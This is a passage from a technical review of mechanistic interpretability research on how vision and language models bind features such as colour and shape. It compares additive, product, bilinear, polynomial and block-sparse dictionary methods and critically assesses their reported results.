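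Adding concept vectors works for single objects because recognising a familiar concept in a new combination is a different problem from binding. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove that, under certain conditions, linear classifiers can do this reliably only if the embedding is a sum of one vector per concept. Changes to different concepts, such as colour and shape, must also move the embedding in orthogonal directions. The proof does not address binding. In CLIP and similar models, sums of one vector per concept explained about 40% to 60% of the variance, after an adjustment that stops a few strong directions from dominating the score.

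### Models that do generalise

Uselis and colleagues trained models from scratch to find out whether a pooled vector can follow a binding rule at all. Each model had two transformers of about 20 million parameters, one for scenes and one for queries. The scenes were sequences of tokens for up to two objects. Each object had two or more concepts, and each concept had a fixed number of values. For example, three concepts with 50 values each gave $50^3 = 125{,}000$ possible objects. The researchers varied the share of objects that appeared in training and tested on scenes made only of held-out objects. They checked whether the real objects scored higher than those formed by swapping their concepts.

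Binding did generalise once the models had seen enough of the possible objects. With 400 possible objects, high accuracy required seeing about half of them, and with 2,500 or more it began at around 30%. In the largest setting, object recognition rose from below chance when the models had seen 30% of the objects to nearly perfect at 40%. The researchers tested only in steps of ten percentage points, so the change may be less abrupt than it looks. Concept recognition generalised much earlier.

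The required share falls as the number of objects grows, but the required number rises steeply, from about 200 to between 37,500 and 50,000 objects. The largest setting has only 150 concept values, so these models needed far more examples than a learner that already assumed a rule for combining those values would need.

These models differ from CLIP in more than coverage. Their training included queries for single objects, with swapped concepts among the wrong answers, so it rewarded binding directly. CLIP's training rarely does, because few captions in a batch differ only in which adjective goes with which noun. The models' token sequences also marked where each object began and ended, but binding didn't depend on these markers. It still generalised in a version that took pixels as input, where the objects were coloured squares with coloured borders, even when the images were noisy and the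 squares overlapped. Separating the effect of coverage from that of the training signal would require a model trained on the same objects without the swapped queries.

The small networks that had failed on CLIP could predict these models' embeddings for held-out objects. Even narrow networks did well, although the advantage of wider ones grew with the number of objects.

### Sums and products

Uselis and colleagues next compared three formulas for the embedding of a scene with two objects and two types of concept. Let $c_{ik}$ be the value of concept $k$ in object $i$. The additive formula is

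$$\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2} u_{k,c_{ik}}.$$

The second formula adds a product for each object:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2} u_{k,c_{ik}} + \sum_{i=1}^{2}\prod_{k=1}^{2} v_{i,k,c_{ik}}.$$

The third adds one global product over all the concepts in the scene:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2} u_{k,c_{ik}} + \prod_{i=1}^{2}\prod_{k=1}^{2} v_{i,k,c_{ik}}.$$

The products multiply vectors coordinate by coordinate. Suppose red is $(2,1)$, blue is $(1,2)$, square is $(1,3)$ and circle is $(3,1)$, and ignore the fact that the $v$ vectors also depend on whether an object comes first or second. A red square and a blue circle then contribute

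$$(2,3) + (3,2) = (5,5),$$

while a red circle and a blue square contribute

$$(6,1) + (1,6) = (7,7).$$

The result has as many coordinates as each concept vector, so it is much smaller than the outer product in a tensor product representation.

All three formulas predicted concepts well. The additive formula failed on held-out objects, while both product formulas recovered much of the models' binding. The global product did best, especially when there were many possible objects.

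The additive formula had to fail because it gives both of our scenes the same vector. It would still fail with separate concept vectors for the first and second object. If we list the objects in the scene with a red square and a blue circle in both orders and add the two embeddings, the total contains every concept once in each position. The scene with a red circle and a blue square gives the same total. Cosine similarity ranks the queries for a scene by their dot products with a single scene vector, so when the two totals are equal, no choice of query vectors can rank the correct objects first in all four lists. A model that passes the object test must therefore have some part that isn't a sum over concepts. Empirically, a simple product can describe this part well enough to predict objects left out of the fit.

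The advantage of the global product is harder to interpret. If each factor is 1 plus a deviation, multiplying out gives

$$(1+a)(1+b)(1+c)(1+d) = 1 + a + b + c + d + ab + cd + \dots$$

If $a$ and $b$ belong to the first object and $c$ and $d$ to the second, the terms $ab$ and $cd$ are products within objects, while the remaining terms include products such as $ac$, which mix the two objects. The global formula can represent everything the formula with one product per object can, as well as interactions between objects. Its better fit therefore doesn't show which kind of product the models rely on.

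Uselis and colleagues also fitted the global product to about 500 models with different training settings, using half of the objects each time. The formula generally predicted embeddings better for models that recognised held-out objects better, though the relationship was somewhat weaker with 125,000 objects. We would expect some correlation with any formula, because if a model has no consistent rule for embedding new objects, no formula fitted to other objects can predict those embeddings. Fitting all three formulas to the 500 models would show whether the product differs from the other two in this respect. None of these experiments edited the product terms inside a model, so the evidence for multiplication comes only from prediction.

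Fitted to CLIP and DINOv2, the global product predicted concepts but almost no held-out objects.

### Crowded scenes

A result from Huang and colleagues complicates the picture for DINOv2. Their quadratic probes found pairing information in its summary token that linear probes missed. They then built a version in which the probes for different objects share weights:

$$\ell(x) = x^{\top} U_{\text{colour}}^{\top} V_{\text{shape}}\, x + b.$$

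Every red object uses the same $U_{\text{red}}$ and every square uses the same $V_{\text{square}}$, but each object has its own $b$. The shared probes used a sixth as many parameters as separate probes and recovered about 15.5 bits of information about the objects, compared with 17.9 for the separate probes.

So a rule that reuses colours and shapes can read most of the available pairings from DINOv2, although the formulas above couldn't predict its embeddings. Reading out an object only requires part of the vector to follow a rule, while prediction has to get the whole object-specific term right. The shared probes were trained on all 64 objects, so these results don't show whether the rule extends to new combinations. Leaving red squares out of training and then looking for them with $U_{\text{red}}$ and $V_{\text{square}}$ would test this directly.

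The number of objects also matters, since a sum of object vectors may be a good approximation only when there are few of them. If the summary token were such a sum even with the 18 objects in these images, the linear probes should have worked too, because 64 vectors fit easily into about a thousand dimensions. Koishigarina and colleagues saw a milder decline in CLIP, where the accuracy of linear probes on images fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% as the number of objects grew.

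Ordinary photographs remain largely untested, because these experiments need every combination of known features. The closest attempt by Uselis and colleagues used 625 AI-generated product photos, each of two patterned objects, such as a striped mug next to a floral vase. Summing the object vectors identified the right scene among all 625 in 54% of cases, far above chance but well below the 93% for CLIP on PUG:SPARE.

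### The same latents for different mechanisms

All of these methods start from labelled objects and concepts. Uselis and colleagues did not train a dictionary, but their results suggest what one would contain. The 400 objects in the captions are few enough for each to have a composite latent, and such latents fit the evidence that CLIP treats each combination as a separate case. For the largest models trained from scratch, a latent for each object would be redundant if vectors for the concept values and a rule for multiplying them can represent the same objects.

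A flat dictionary can't multiply latents, however. If a model computes its pairings by a product, a dictionary trained on it could only represent them with composite latents or leave them in the reconstruction error. It might therefore learn the same "red square" latent from a model that has memorised red squares and from one that could handle a red square it had never seen. Researchers could test this well on the models trained from scratch, where they can choose the coverage to produce both kinds. If the dictionaries look alike, distinguishing the two kinds of model would require a decoder that multiplies latents or a test on held-out objects.

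## Products of features in bilinear and polynomial autoencoders

Some autoencoders can multiply features. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, do this in the encoder, where each latent is the product of two measurements of the activation. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, instead multiply the strengths of ordinary latents in the decoder. Where the multiplication happens matters for binding, because a decoder can only use what the encoder passes on.

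### Latents that multiply two readings

Call the dot product of an activation with some direction a reading. An ordinary latent takes one reading and applies a threshold. A bilinear latent takes two readings and multiplies them:

$$f_j(x) = (l_j \cdot x)(r_j \cdot x).$$

If $l_j$ measures "red" and $r_j$ measures "square", and the two directions are at right angles, the latent has strength 1 on $v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{square}}$ and 0 on $v_{\text{red}}$ alone. It also has strength 1 on $-v_{\text{red}} - v_{\text{square}}$, because two negative measurements have a positive product.

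Multiplying out the formula gives a weighted sum of products of pairs of coordinates, $x_a x_b$. These products are the entries of the outer product $X = xx^{\top}$, so the latent is quadratic in $x$ but linear in $X$. The autoencoder therefore reconstructs $X$ instead of $x$, and it decodes with the same directions that it uses to encode:

$$\hat{X} = \sum_j f_j(x)\, l_j r_j^{\top}.$$

Little is lost by changing the target, since $X$ determines $x$ up to its overall sign.

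$X$ is very large, though. Dooms and Gauderis worked mainly with layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-0.6B, whose activations have 1,024 coordinates, so each outer product has over a million entries. They avoid computing it by expanding the squared error:

$$\|\hat{X} - X\|^2 = f^{\top} K f - 2 f^{\top} f + \|x\|^4, \qquad K_{ij} = (l_i \cdot l_j)(r_i \cdot r_j).$$

This needs only the latent strengths, the length of $x$ and dot products between the learned directions. An autoencoder with 16,384 latents took about ten minutes to train on one consumer graphics card.

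The formula for $f_j$ has no step that sets a latent to exactly zero, so the training loss encourages sparsity by penalising a density measure. This measure is 0 when a latent responds to a single token and 1 when it responds equally strongly to all of them. A latent that responds equally strongly to 4% of tokens and is zero on the rest would score about 0.2. Raising the penalty lowered the average density from 0.6 to 0.2 without worsening reconstruction.

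### Grouping latents into surfaces

Adding two quadratic latents gives another quadratic latent, whereas adding two flat latents only gives a flat latent with a new direction. For example, if $w_1$ and $w_2$ are orthogonal and have equal length, $(w_1 \cdot x)^2 + (w_2 \cdot x)^2$ is constant on any circle in their plane centred at the origin. One such latent can cover activations arranged in a ring, where a flat dictionary might need several.

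To find such groups, Dooms and Gauderis added a narrow layer that forces the 16,384 latents through 2,048 mixtures. Latents that help reconstruct the same inputs tend to share mixtures. The researchers picked latents with many strong partners, combined the ten strongest members of each group into one quadratic form, and found its three most important directions by eigendecomposition. These directions come from the autoencoder's weights alone. When they projected activations onto these directions, the first digits of years formed an off-centre circle, and different senses of "new" formed a triangle. About half of the 50 or so groups they inspected had some visible nonlinear structure, and the published pictures show the most interesting of those.

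Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, build the grouping into training. Each latent is a weighted sum of squared readings from a shared set of directions:

$$z_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\,(w_j \cdot x)^2.$$

The paper compares three versions. The strictest allows one squared reading per latent, the grouped version keeps only 0.1% of the weights $C_{ij}$ (about 16 per latent, with 16,384 shared directions), and the third leaves the weights unrestricted. In Qwen 3.5 0.8B, the unrestricted version had the lowest reconstruction error at every layer tested and the strictest had the highest. Five dimensions captured most of what a typical latent in the grouped version responds to, while unrestricted latents spread over nearly all the available dimensions, which would make them hard to interpret.

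Some of the grouped latents have an interpretable shape. One places uses of "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another is positive or negative on the word "in" depending on whether a time or a place follows. But these are relations among the meanings of single tokens and don't connect an entity to its attribute.

Both papers report lower reconstruction error than a TopK autoencoder at most layers, after converting the TopK error into an error on $X$, which roughly doubles it. This comparison gives the bilinear autoencoders an advantage, because they were trained to reconstruct $X$ and could use a graded value from every latent, while the TopK versions were trained to reconstruct $x$ with only 32 or 50 active latents per token. When Dooms and Gauderis kept only the largest products for each token, they needed more than 500 for competitive reconstruction. The lower error therefore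 shows that the activations have regular second-order structure, but not that bilinear latents give a shorter description of a token.

### Multiplying latents in the decoder

PolySAE keeps the ordinary encoder, so each latent still has one direction that switches it on. If $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder direction, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{r=1}^{R} \Big(\sum_i U_{ir} z_i\Big)^2 c_r + \lambda_3\,(\text{a similar cubic term}).$$

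The first two terms are a flat dictionary. In the third, each of $R$ channels takes a weighted sum of all the latents, squares it and adds the result along a direction $c_r$. Squaring a sum produces products, so two different latents $i$ and $j$ together contribute

$$2\lambda_2\, z_i z_j \sum_r U_{ir} U_{jr}\, c_r.$$

With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own direction. For GPT-2 Small, Koromilas and colleagues instead had all the pairs share 64 channels, which adds about 3% to the number of parameters.

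The main example for PolySAE is the word "Starbucks" in a passage about coffee, where a latent for "star" and a latent for coffee and tea were both active. Suppose "star" points along $(1,0,0)$, "coffee" along $(0,1,0)$ and the brand along $(0,0,1)$. A flat dictionary with only the first two latents can only produce vectors in the plane they span. PolySAE can add $z_{\text{star}}\, z_{\text{coffee}}\,(0,0,1)$ and so represent the brand without a Starbucks latent. On the same token, an ordinary autoencoder trained for comparison had an active latent for Apple and Google.

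### Probing, interaction weights and steering

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary autoencoders on four language models, using three ways of enforcing sparsity for each. They tested the latents on six classification datasets, covering professions, news topics, languages, programming languages, product categories and review sentiment. For each label, a probe could use only the most informative latent. PolySAE's F1 scores averaged about 8 percentage points higher.

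The paper also gives the improvement when the probe can use five latents, so we can calculate PolySAE's lead in that case. The table averages the lead over the three sparsity methods.

| Model | PolySAE's lead with one latent | PolySAE's lead with five latents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Pythia 410M | 9.5 points | 9.0 points |
| Pythia 1.4B | 8.5 points | 8.7 points |
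| Gemma 2 2B | 3.3 points | 0.3 points |

For plain TopK autoencoders, the average lead across the four models shrinks from 5.8 points to 0.8. So for GPT-2, and for TopK in general, much of the gain comes from concentrating in one latent the information that an ordinary autoencoder spreads over a few. This concentration is useful for interpretation but has little to do with composition.

The probes read only the latents, so the product terms can only have improved these scores by changing what the encoder learned. Other changes to the decoder may have helped too. In a separate comparison on GPT-2, requiring the columns of $U$ to be orthogonal raised F1 by 2.9 points without adding any products. Comparing PolySAE with a version that has the same constraint but fixes $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ at zero would show how much the products contribute.

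The reconstruction results don't suggest that the products were essential. PolySAE includes every flat decoder as a special case, yet its reconstruction error was higher in seven of the twelve comparisons and lower in three, though the differences were small. If the activations contained large product terms that a flat dictionary missed, we would expect PolySAE to reduce the error more consistently.

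Koromilas and colleagues also tested whether PolySAE only learns which latents tend to occur together. The strength of the decoder's interaction between each pair of latents had a correlation of 0.06 with how often both were active on the same token. For an ordinary autoencoder, the covariance between latents had a correlation of 0.82 with the same kind of count, but this is largely expected because covariance is itself a measure of co-occurrence. The 0.06 correlation rules out the idea that PolySAE's interaction weights just reflect how often latents occur together. It doesn't show that the weights encode composition, because randomly chosen weights would also have a correlation near zero.

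A language model judge provided more direct evidence by scoring how well the contexts for 70,000 interacting pairs of latents matched each pair's combined meaning. It scored 12% of the pairs above 0.9. The evaluation lacks a baseline score for pairs that occur together but interact weakly.

In the steering experiment, the researchers chose 27 combinations, such as Canada and oil for the Keystone pipeline, and wrote 12 prompts for each. They added the decoder directions of both latents to GPT-2's activations and checked how highly the model ranked the target word. PolySAE's directions improved the rank in 230 of the 324 cases and worsened it in 3. They also did better than an ordinary autoencoder's directions on 21 of the 27 combinations. Given a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline, the model continued with "Keystone XL" under PolySAE's directions and "Trans Mountain pipeline"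 under the ordinary ones. Trans Mountain is also a Canadian oil pipeline, so the ordinary directions also produced an answer that fit the combination.

The researchers added $d_i + d_j$, the sum of the two ordinary directions, but not the product direction. Their conclusion that the learned interaction directions steer the model is therefore too strong. The experiment supports the view that PolySAE learns better single latents. The 27 combinations also came from the paper's examples of successful PolySAE interactions, which probably favoured PolySAE.

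Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, measured how much products contribute. He trained an ordinary autoencoder on OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict its reconstruction errors from its latents, using a linear part and a part with pairwise products. This reduced the error by 23.4%, but 95.5% of the correction came from the linear part, which in effect chooses better decoder directions. He also trained all the parts together and measured how much the language model's predictions shifted when it ran on reconstructed activations. The linear part reduced this shift by 50.9%, the products alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. These results suggest that products of latents add little beyond a better linear decoder, at least in the one layer of one model he tested.

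### Identical strengths give identical reconstructions

PolySAE's reconstruction depends on the activation only through the latent strengths. If two activations $x_1$ and $x_2$ produce the same strengths, they get the same reconstruction, however many products the decoder computes. The best single guess for both is their midpoint, so the average squared error is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\|x_1 - x_2\|^2.$$

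Take the red square with a blue circle, and the red circle with a blue square. Suppose the network records the pairing in one extra coordinate, which is $1$ for the first scene and $-1$ for the second. A dictionary with a latent for each colour and shape assigns $(1,1,1,1)$ to both scenes. The products are no help:

| Product of latents | Red square, blue circle | Red circle, blue square |
|---|---|---|
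| red × square | 1 | 1 |
| red × circle | 1 | 1 |
| blue × square | 1 | 1 |
| blue × circle | 1 | 1 |

The decoder has to output the same value for the extra coordinate in both cases. Its best output is 0, which is off by 1 each time. Reducing this error would require the encoder to have another latent that reads the pairing coordinate, and a flat decoder could use that latent just as well.

The same argument applies to Starbucks. Koromilas and colleagues point out that a flat dictionary with latents for "star" and "coffee" can't distinguish the brand from a text where the two ideas merely occur together. PolySAE can't either if the latents have the same strengths in both cases, since it will add the brand direction both times. But it can represent a meaning beyond the sum of two latents when they *usually* combine in the same way. Likewise, if an activation holds only a red square, the product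 of "red" and "square" can supply the pair-specific term $w_{\text{red,square}}$, and 100 latents plus some shared channels might replace 2,500 composites. This fails when two objects share an activation, because the decoder also adds terms for objects that aren't there.

Products become more useful when the strengths carry the pairing. Suppose again that one object's features have strength 2 and the other's have strength 1, as in the code adapted from *Order by Scale*. The expression

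$$(z_{\text{red}} - z_{\text{blue}})(z_{\text{square}} - z_{\text{circle}})$$

then equals $1$ for the red square and blue circle, whichever of them is stronger, and $-1$ for the red circle and blue square. This is exactly the missing coordinate. PolySAE can compute it with two channels, because any product $ab$ equals $\tfrac{1}{4}\left[(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2\right]$.

A flat decoder can't compute it from these latents. In the first scene, each latent's strength when the red square is stronger and its strength when the blue circle is stronger add up to 3. The second scene gives the same totals, so a linear formula must give both scenes the same average output. A polynomial decoder could therefore do something new for binding, but only if the encoder has preserved the pairing in the latents' strengths. Nobody seems to have combined a polynomial decoder with graded latents like those in *Sparse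 Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*.

### A conjunction with visible factors

Bilinear latents compute their products before any information is discarded, so the argument about identical strengths doesn't affect them in the same way. The small transformer in *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* is a useful example because its fact addresses are close to $\mu + u_E + v_R$, the sum of a mean, an entity vector and a relation vector. Suppose that, after subtracting $\mu$, the dot product with direction $l$ is 1 for Alice and 0 for everyone else, and the dot product with $r$ is 1 for "lives-in" and 0 for other relations.

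| Address | Reading for Alice | Reading for lives-in | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, lives-in | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice, works-in | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob, lives-in | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob, works-in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The latent picks out exactly one of the four addresses. It is still a composite latent, so covering all 1,000 addresses would take 1,000 such latents. An ordinary latent could do the same by adding the two readings, subtracting 1 and setting negative results to zero. The advantage of the bilinear latent is that its weights come in two parts, so someone could in principle see that it detects both Alice and "lives-in".

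A plain bilinear autoencoder doesn't make this easy, because nothing requires the latents for "Alice, lives-in" and "Alice, works-in" to use the same direction for Alice. The autoencoders of Dooms and colleagues share directions among latents, but only 15% to 50% of the latents matched between autoencoders with different sparsity penalties. The overall subspaces matched by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. The factors of any one latent may therefore depend on the training run. Their description of a sum of two squares as a "conjunction detector" is also misleading, because the sum can be larger when only one reading is nonzero. Readings of 2 and 0 give 4, while two readings of 1 give 2. A conjunction needs a product, or equivalently a difference of two squares.

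An autoencoder called KronSAE forces latents to share their factors. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, arrange latents in groups. Each group has $m$ readings of one kind and $n$ of another, and every combination of the two gives a latent:

$$z_{ij} = \begin{cases}\sqrt{u_i v_j} & \text{if } u_i > 0 \text{ and } v_j > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

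Requiring both readings to be positive also prevents two negative readings from giving a positive product. Fifty colours and fifty shapes would fit in one group with 100 readings and 2,500 latents. The decoder is flat, with a separate direction for each latent. If training contained no red triangles, the encoder could still compute the "red triangle" latent from its learned readings for red and triangle, but the decoder would not have learned that latent's direction.

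Kurochkin and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B with four readings of each kind per group, so 8,192 readings produced 16,384 latents. Reconstruction was close to that of a TopK autoencoder, and the latents scored higher on automated interpretability tests. The individual readings were less interpretable than their products. In one group, a single reading responded to the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual ideas, and the reading it was paired with determined which of these the latent responded to. Another pair produced a latent for steroids and hormones, which neither reading suggested on its own.

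This suggests that factored latents may not separate Alice from "lives-in". Training rewards good reconstruction, and two ambiguous factors can produce a clear latent just as well as two meaningful ones. The outcome might be better in the small transformer, where the underlying parts are known to be separate, but the KronSAE paper reports no tests on activations of that kind.

### Matches that a linear reading cannot see

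A product can do more than detect two familiar features together. Suppose a network marks the features of one object with a plus sign and those of the other with a minus sign, and which object gets the plus varies from one input to the next. Listing red, blue, square and circle in that order, the scenes are

$$\text{red square, blue circle: } (1,-1,1,-1) \text{ or } (-1,1,-1,1)$$

$$\text{red circle, blue square: } (1,-1,-1,1) \text{ or } (-1,1,1,-1).$$

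Any linear reading changes sign when the signs of the objects change, so no threshold on one such reading can separate the first scene from the second in every case. The product of the red and square readings is always $1$ in the first scene and $-1$ in the second. A bilinear autoencoder cannot detect the overall sign of an activation, but this does not matter here because the pairing does not depend on that sign.

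Products of features are relevant to Wattenberg and Viégas's worry about arbitrary identifiers, because a product can respond directly to a match. A product doesn't help if the pooled vector is only a sum of concept vectors.

There is some evidence that a real network stores pairings in a form that can be recovered with products. Huang and colleagues' quadratic probes recovered far more of the binding information in DINOv2's summary token than their linear probes did. Apart from their linear and constant terms, the quadratic probes have the same algebraic form as Dooms and colleagues' latents. But Huang and colleagues trained the probes on labels for each object, while an unsupervised autoencoder would learn whichever quadratic patterns best reconstruct $X$, which may be unrelated to binding.

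No one has yet tested whether bilinear autoencoders or PolySAE recover entity–attribute binding. The bilinear papers contain no causal experiments, and PolySAE's classification tasks mostly require only recognising a topic, language or tone. DINOv2's summary token would be a good place to start testing bilinear latents, since the objects are known and linear probes already fail there. Language models that keep each item at its own token would need a version that takes its two readings from two activations. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt's measure of binding strength already has this form.

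## Blocks of directions and curved feature manifolds

A bilinear latent can respond to a whole ring of activations, but its single strength does not show where on the ring an activation lies. A block is a small group of directions that a dictionary switches on or off together. It uses several numbers to record the activation's position in the subspace those directions span. Blocks suit properties whose values have a natural arrangement, such as hue or the day of the week. One colour block could replace fifty colour latents, so a dictionary of parts could be much smaller. It is less clear that blocks help to pair colours with shapes.

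### Days of the week on a circle

Much of the interest in such features goes back to a 2024 paper by Engels, Michaud and colleagues, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped the latents of ordinary sparse autoencoders by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, one arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, and two others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

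Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into two parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might form a reducible feature, since each could vary without the other. A point on a circle is irreducible because each coordinate limits what the other can be.

The researchers also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers fitted a two-dimensional subspace where the days lie on a circle, moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's point on it, and set everything outside the subspace to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation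 did, so the position on the circle was nearly sufficient to specify the day. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 questions right, about what guessing would give, so finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model can compute with it.

However, the circle may not be a continuous scale. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than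 0.02 hours, whereas a step of the same length in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed, later activations changed slowly near each of the seven days and quickly between them. They conclude that the days are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Part of this pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, and days are discrete, so hue might behave differently. But for a property with only seven values, a block saves little compared with seven latents.

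### How a flat dictionary covers a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the usual sum of feature directions to include curves and surfaces. In their additive mixture of manifolds, an activation is

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i.$$

Each $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a curve or surface, such as a circle of hues, within a small subspace. The set $S$ contains the few manifolds active on this input, and each contributes one point $m_i$. If every manifold is a straight ray, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

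A circle spans only two dimensions, but sparsity favours representing it with many latents in a flat dictionary. Suppose the circle has radius one and the latents point right, up, left and down. Two of them at a time can reconstruct any point. The point at 45 degrees needs the right and up latents at strength 0.71 each, for an L1 penalty of 1.41. An extra latent pointing at 45 degrees reconstructs the same point alone, for a penalty of 1. If only one latent may be active at a time, keeping the squared error below 1% everywhere on the circle takes 32 evenly spaced latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues more generally that the standard training objective favours adding such directions over using only a basis for the subspace. The same incentive favours a "red square" latent over separate latents for "red" and "square".

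Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways to cover a manifold. The table's last column gives the sign of the direct statistical link between the latents involved.

| Pattern | Latents active at one point | Moving along the manifold | Link between latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | About as many as the subspace has dimensions | The same latents change in strength | Positive |
| Shattering | One or very few | Each latent gives way to the next | Negative |
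| Dilution | Several redundant ones | Overlapping sets replace one another | Mixed |

To estimate these links, they record each latent as on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$) and fit an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets:

$$\log p(s) = h^{\top} s + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s^{\top} J s + \text{constant}.$$

The vector $h$ accounts for how often each latent is active, so the entry $J_{ij}$ of the symmetric matrix $J$ measures whether latents $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together, given the other latents.

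In a synthetic test, each activation was the sum of points from four of 48 known manifolds. TopK autoencoders with 512 latents came closest to compact capture with about four active latents, and shifted towards dilution as more latents were active. Even the closest case must have been partial, because the manifolds span 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four of them completely would take about ten active latents.

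Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and studied manifolds for properties such as colour, temperature and age. The number of latents needed to reconstruct a manifold was well above the number of dimensions it spans, which is the characteristic sign of dilution. For years, most autoencoders learned some latents for the last digit, which become active every ten years, and others for the decade. A last-digit latent therefore recurs across decades, much as "red" would recur across shapes, rather than detecting one stretch of the curve.

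A researcher could try to reassemble a manifold afterwards by grouping latents. Bhalla and colleagues compared several measures for grouping them, using three manifolds with three latents each. The Ising links and a simpler measure of joint activity worked best, while the cosine similarity that Engels and colleagues had used did not recover the groups. Measures of joint activity are risky for binding, however, because if red things are usually square, "red" and "square" will be active together and may look like two dimensions of a single manifold.

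### Selecting whole blocks

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, build the grouping into the dictionary instead. In their block-sparse featurizers, block $g$ has a small matrix of directions $D_g$ and a list of coordinates $z_g$. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in K} D_g z_g,$$

where $K$ contains the few blocks with the largest norms $\|z_g\|$. A block with coordinates $(3, -4)$ has norm 5 and would be selected ahead of one with coordinates $(4, 0)$. The norm indicates how strongly the property is present, and the coordinates give its value. They can take any value, positive or negative, so a point can lie anywhere in the block's subspace.

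The method selects blocks by the norm of their coordinates because the coordinates have no meaning individually. Rotating a block's directions and coordinates together changes neither the reconstruction nor the norm. To interpret a block, Fel and colleagues apply principal component analysis to its contributions and look at how they vary.

They tested three variants:

- The vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps a fixed number of blocks.
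- The Grassmannian version also keeps a fixed number, but the directions within each block must be orthogonal and have length one. Its encoder reuses the decoder's directions, multiplied by one learned scale for all blocks.
- The group lasso version shrinks every block by multiplying its coordinates by $\max(1 - \theta_g/\|z_g\|,\, 0)$, where $\theta_g$ is a learned threshold. A block with a norm below its threshold switches off. Training also penalises the sum of the norms.

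For a synthetic test, Fel and colleagues built activations from 128 known features in 128 dimensions. Half the features were straight segments and half were curved manifolds, and each activation contained four features. They matched each feature to one block and measured how much of the feature's contribution that block reconstructed. The average $R^2$ was between 0.93 and 0.97 for the three variants, close to the 0.99 reached when the true subspaces were known. A TopK autoencoder reached about 0.53, even though it could combine as many latents per feature as the feature had dimensions when it was scored.

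The test data exactly follow the assumptions behind blocks, so these scores show that training can find such structure when it exists, but not that networks contain it.

A mixture of factor analysers, another method in the test, fails in a way that resembles composite latents, although it uses subspaces rather than single directions. It divides activation space into regions and assigns each activation mainly to one of them. If hue and shape vary separately, each region has to represent a combination of the two, so ten ranges of hue and ten of shape need a hundred regions. The method's $R^2$ was 0.38. When Fel and colleagues kept the learned subspaces but added up their contributions, $R^2$ rose to 0.88.

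### How many dimensions a concept uses

Larger blocks always improve reconstruction, so reconstruction can't determine the right size. Fel and colleagues instead compared description lengths, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy. With $G$ blocks and $k$ of them active, the total is

$$L(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L(z) + L(r) + \tfrac{1}{N}L(D).$$

The terms are the bits needed to identify the active blocks, the bits for their coordinates, the bits for the remaining error, and the bits for the dictionary divided by $N$ tokens. Identifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, identifying the same 48 directions individually, out of 24,576, would take about 497 bits.

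On image-patch activations from the vision model DINOv3, the Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. The vanilla version did best with one to three, so single directions were sometimes best. Fel and colleagues caution that description lengths differ little near the minimum. They also found that blocks used between two and four dimensions on average, even when 16 were available.

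Some of the learned blocks are persuasive examples of reuse across objects. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, with the sun moving around them. One block tracked the amount of sunlight on the object and another the shadow it cast, and both responded to all twelve models. A dictionary of composites would have needed separate latents for "sunlit cow" and "sunlit teapot".

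In the older image model InceptionV1, individual neurons and ordinary latents each respond to a narrow range of curve orientations, whereas a single 16-dimensional block covered every orientation. The block's contribution traced a more complex path than a circle. As the curve in the image made one full turn, a component with 59% of the variance went round once, one with 18% went round twice, and one with 12% went round three times.

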